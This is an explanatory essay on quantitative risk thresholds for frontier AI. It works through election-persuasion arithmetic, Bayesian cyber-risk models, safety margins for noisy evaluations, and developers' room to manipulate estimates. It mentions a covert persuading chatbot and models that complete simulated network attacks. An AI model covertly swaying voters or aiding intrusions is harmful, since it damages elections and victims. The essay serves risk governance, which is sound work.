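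Suppose a regulator wants to set a capability threshold for persuasion in a two-way election. The regulator will tolerate $100 million of expected harm from any one chatbot and puts the harm of a wrong result at $10 billion, so it will tolerate a 1% chance that the chatbot changes the result. The race is even, with a probability density of 0.1 per point, and a tenth of voters use the chatbot. The smallest effect on those users that matters is then 0.5 points.

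A developer can't measure that effect before release, but it can pay people to argue with the chatbot and see how far they move. In the basic income experiment, open arguments moved opinion by 21 points and the covert chatbot moved it by one. If the regulator therefore assumes that 5% of the test score carries over to ordinary use, the threshold is a test score of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10 points. In general:

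highest acceptable test score = tolerated expected harm ÷ (size of harm × density × 2 × reach × carry-over)

Each row of the table changes one link and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Value used | Another defensible value | New threshold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated expected harm | $100 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Size of the harm | $10 billion | $30 billion | 3.3 |
| Density at the threshold | 0.1 (level race) | 0.0135 (8-point lead) | 74 |
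| Reach | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| Carry-over | 5% | 14% | 3.6 |
| Test score | Chatbot tested as it is | Extra training could make it 51% more persuasive | 6.6 |

The tolerated harm is a choice, but the next four links are estimates. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the threshold could be wrong by a factor of about nine (3^√4), putting it anywhere from 1.1 to 90 points. The 21 points of the basic income experiment are well inside that range, so the calculation can't show whether such a chatbot should be over the threshold. It does show that the density should be investigated first, because it changes the answer most and polls already provide information about it.

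### Models with more links

Researchers have built much larger versions of this calculation for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with specific attack scenarios. For each scenario, assessors estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done, first for attacks made without AI. They then ask experts how these values would change if attackers used AI systems that could solve progressively harder test problems. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range of expected damage for each test score.

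A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack. It represented each as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to define the thresholds themselves, because assessors can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one network and update it as evidence arrives.

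The links in a chain like this often depend on one another. Suppose a provider is equally likely to run a restrained chatbot, which moves its users by 1 point and reaches 10% of voters, or a pushy one, which moves its users by 5 points but reaches only 2% of voters because it drives most people away. Either way, the average effect across the electorate is 0.1 points. Multiplying the average effect on users (3 points) by the average reach (6%) gives 0.18 points, which is 80% too high.

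A network can represent that dependence, but only if someone estimates it, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is rarely justified. They also point out that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent feedback such as a bank run. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascades over time. For those harms, it may not be possible to work backwards to a test score.

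### When one mistake is worse than the other

Even with a good model, an assessor can usually give only a probability *p* that an AI system is over the line. If the developer takes precautions and the system was safe, the false alarm costs *C* in delay and lost benefits. If the developer does nothing and the system was dangerous, the miss costs *k* times as much. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *k* × *C*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

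*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, or 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

The cost of a miss here is the harm the precaution would have prevented, minus the cost of the precaution. Suppose a dangerous system would do $1 billion of harm and a precaution costs $10 million. If the precaution would prevent all the harm, *k* is 99 and the trigger is 1%. If it would prevent only half, *k* is 49 and the trigger is 2%.

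Cheap precautions should therefore start earlier than expensive ones. With the same $1 billion at stake, monitoring that costs $1 million and prevents half the harm is worthwhile above a 0.2% chance of danger, while a delay that costs $100 million and prevents all of it is worthwhile only above 10%. UK nuclear regulation is similarly graded. For each plant, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

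Under this rule, a developer that acts whenever the probability of danger reaches 1% will be wrong about 99 times in 100 at that level. Those false alarms are justified if *k* really is 99, but people who see one after another may stop taking them seriously. The rule also depends heavily on the choice of *k*, since a large enough value would justify precautions against almost anything.

### How large should the safety margin be?

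The same rule gives the safety margin for an imprecise test. In the election example, the regulator wants precautions if the chatbot's true score is above 10 points. A persuasion test with 1,000 people in each group has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If nothing else is known about the chatbot, a measured score of 7.1 leaves a 10% chance that the true score is above 10. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should therefore take precautions at a measured score of 7.1 or higher.

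| People per group | Score at which to act if a miss costs 9 times as much | If it costs 99 times as much | 99 times, and training could add 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The last column allows for ability that the test failed to bring out. A larger test reduces the margin needed for noise, but not the margin needed for this missed ability. Testers have to either train, instruct and equip the system as well as a determined user would, or assume that such a user would get more out of it than they did.

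Hacking tests have the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that precautions begin once a model can sometimes complete all 32 steps of *The Last Ones*, the simulated network attack. It would fix the computing budget at 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), because a tenfold increase to that level had improved performance by up to 59% with no sign of leveling off. A fixed budget makes results comparable between companies, but an attacker with more money can exceed it, so a model that always fails at 100 million tokens may succeed with more.

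Anterola and colleagues would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one noisy run. But the lower end of the interval they chose rises above zero as soon as a single run succeeds. This matters little, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. The more serious danger is that evaluators will miss a real capability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, and it takes 299 straight failures to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%.

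### Four designs

A fixed capability threshold works best when a missing ability prevents the harm, as in an attack that requires every step to succeed. The developer can test for that ability before release, which matters because nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it. A fixed threshold works less well for persuasion, because a model with the same test score is almost harmless in a landslide election but dangerous in a close one.

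One remedy is to lower the capability threshold when the world is near a harm threshold. A small shift in votes is about 18 times as likely to change the winner in a level race as in a congressional race picked at random, so the same tolerated risk allows only an eighteenth of the effect. A model's abilities don't change as an election approaches, so in practice the provider would add precautions before the vote, such as frequent audits of its chatbot's political answers. These would have to start early, because part of the effect of persuasion can last for months. Someone would also have to decide which races are close. Covering every national election would be simpler and less open to dispute.

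Setting a stricter threshold for a particular bank could backfire. If the authorities announced that chatbots must take special care with what they tell people about one bank, every depositor would learn that the authorities think it is weak. The rule would have to apply to all banks at once or stay confidential.

Limits on reach and concealment can reduce risk without reducing the model's ability. In the election formula, risk is proportional to reach, so cutting a chatbot's share of voters from 50% to 10% lowers risk as much as making it 80% less persuasive. A legislature could get some of this benefit without capping the number of users by banning hidden instructions to persuade and giving auditors the power to look for them. Opponents could then see the campaign and respond to it.

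For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues treat the conditions of release as a multiplier on harm. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage if released to the public. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under public release. Exposure here has to mean use by people who would do harm, because turning away 98.5% of customers achieves little if the attackers are among the rest.

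The last design strengthens society's buffers, so that a push of the same size is less likely to cross the threshold. Deposit insurance is the clearest success, and trading halts give people time to check a report. Recounts are less useful because they still include every vote that a hidden campaign has changed. Rerunning a close election helps if investigators expose the campaign before the second vote, but not if the campaign continues, since it then gets a second chance to influence the result.

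Defenders can also add steps to a chain. A new obstacle that stops half of all attackers halves the success rate, whichever model they use, but only if they can't go around it. If an intruder can try both tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw, and each has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of getting in is 75%. Blocking one route completely only lowers that to 50%. Defenses therefore help most at steps that have no alternative.

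| Kind of threshold | Most suitable design | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | Limits on reach and concealment, tightened before elections | Polls and calendars show when the risk is high | Persuasion can begin before the limits do |
| A bank run or other cascade | Wider buffers | Nobody can predict which push will start it | Insured banks may take more risks |
| A different threshold for each person | Limits on reach among people at risk, plus better support for them | No single level of exposure is safe for everyone | The provider has to recognize who is at risk |
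| A chain of steps | A fixed capability line, plus extra defenses | One missing ability can stop every attempt | Tests may fail to bring out an ability |

Buffers also work against rumors and attacks that involve no AI, and against models from developers that follow no safety policy. But a developer usually can't build them, and building them can take years. A promise of better defenses is a poor reason to release a dangerous model before those defenses exist.

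### When everyone stays below the line

A limit on each system doesn't limit their combined effect. If five chatbots in the election example are each at the 1% limit and all favor the same candidate, together they have about a 5% chance of changing the result. If each is equally likely to favor either candidate, their effects partly cancel and the chance averages about 1.9%.

The total risk from misuse depends on whether new models enable new attackers or only give existing ones more choice. If ten models each give a different attacker an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 9.6%. But if a single attacker would use whichever model was most convenient, ten equally capable models are hardly more dangerous than one.

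A regulator could set a limit on total risk and divide it up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. Dividing a limit among AI companies would be harder, because someone would have to decide how much to reserve for newcomers and what to do when several models become more capable at once. No one yet has the authority to divide a limit this way. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own policy, not for failing to meet a shared standard.

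When developers judge a model's risk against rivals' models, they can miss how risk accumulates, because each model has to look only slightly worse than the one before. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope toward accepting more dangerous models. The problem gets worse if developers also count models they expect rivals to release, because each developer can then justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be.

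A comparison with existing systems can keep the risk per system from rising. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers who allow a small increase in risk over the latest model make a similar comparison, but without this safeguard.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

The main objection to this approach is that it presents guesses as measurements. Murray and colleagues, who are among the researchers who have tried hardest to apply it, partly agree. In the companion study on cyberattacks, they advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part, and these nine disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at a given step. One expert's estimate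 for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. When a language model simulated the experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower.

A developer who wants a looser threshold can also manipulate the numbers without telling an obvious lie about any one link. In the election example, changing four estimates by a factor of 1.5 each in the same direction raises the threshold from 10 points to 51. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a company can get the result it wants this way with "an added veneer of plausibility". Its suggested remedies include having separate assessors estimate each link and having regulators check the estimates.

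Supporters of quantitative thresholds reasonably reply that a threshold expressed in words relies on the same guesses without stating them. If a company decides that a chatbot with a test score of 21 points isn't "substantially" persuasive, and half of all voters use it, the company has accepted a 10.5% chance of changing the result of a level race, under the assumptions of the election example. Outsiders can't challenge the company's guesses about reach or carry-over, because it never had to write them down.

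Others can at least notice when a stated number is wrong. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is thin evidence, but it would be hard even to attempt such a test on a threshold defined only by the word "significant".

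Checking a forecast against events is harder. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate would raise yearly cybercrime damage by about 14%. But the damage estimate they rely on ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 14% rise could easily happen without anyone being able to confirm it.

Rough numbers can still settle a decision if the whole plausible range is on one side of the limit. With the lowest figure for existing damage, the estimate by Anterola and colleagues falls from $67.9 billion to about $13.6 billion. If AI also helps defenders enough to cancel all the added harm from everyday crimes such as phishing, the estimate falls to about $3.7 billion, still above the $1 billion limit. However, their estimates of how much AI adds to attacks are their own judgments, and if these are nearly four times too high, the conclusion reverses. In the election example, the plausible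 thresholds run from 1.1 to 90 points, so the calculation doesn't settle the question. The reply therefore shows that putting a judgment in words hides the guesses behind it, but it doesn't show that numbers always lead to a better decision.

### The case for a simple line

Anterola and colleagues also give a reason to prefer a cruder trigger, the first time a model completes the attack. Whether a model has ever done so is much harder to dispute than whether the right limit is a success rate of 5% or 8%. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking and so required no response. A shared threshold at the first success would have applied to both models.

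Setting a threshold in advance also guards against a company's incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable once it has finished a profitable model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and scored each below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. A company can still weaken a policy that sets an explicit limit, but everyone can see the change.

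A simple threshold soon goes out of date. No model had completed *The Last Ones* before 2026, and by the end of that year the leading models were reliably breaking into a harder network. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a series of thresholds, with stricter ones for finding new software flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets. A fixed threshold can also be wrong from the start if nobody has worked out what risk it implies.

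*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers use risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability threshold, then rely mainly on the threshold when deciding whether to go ahead. This avoids much of the problem. To make the threshold harder to manipulate, a developer could promise to tighten it whenever new evidence warrants, but to loosen it only after publishing its reasons and getting an outside review. It could also promise never to loosen the threshold while a model that would benefit is awaiting release.
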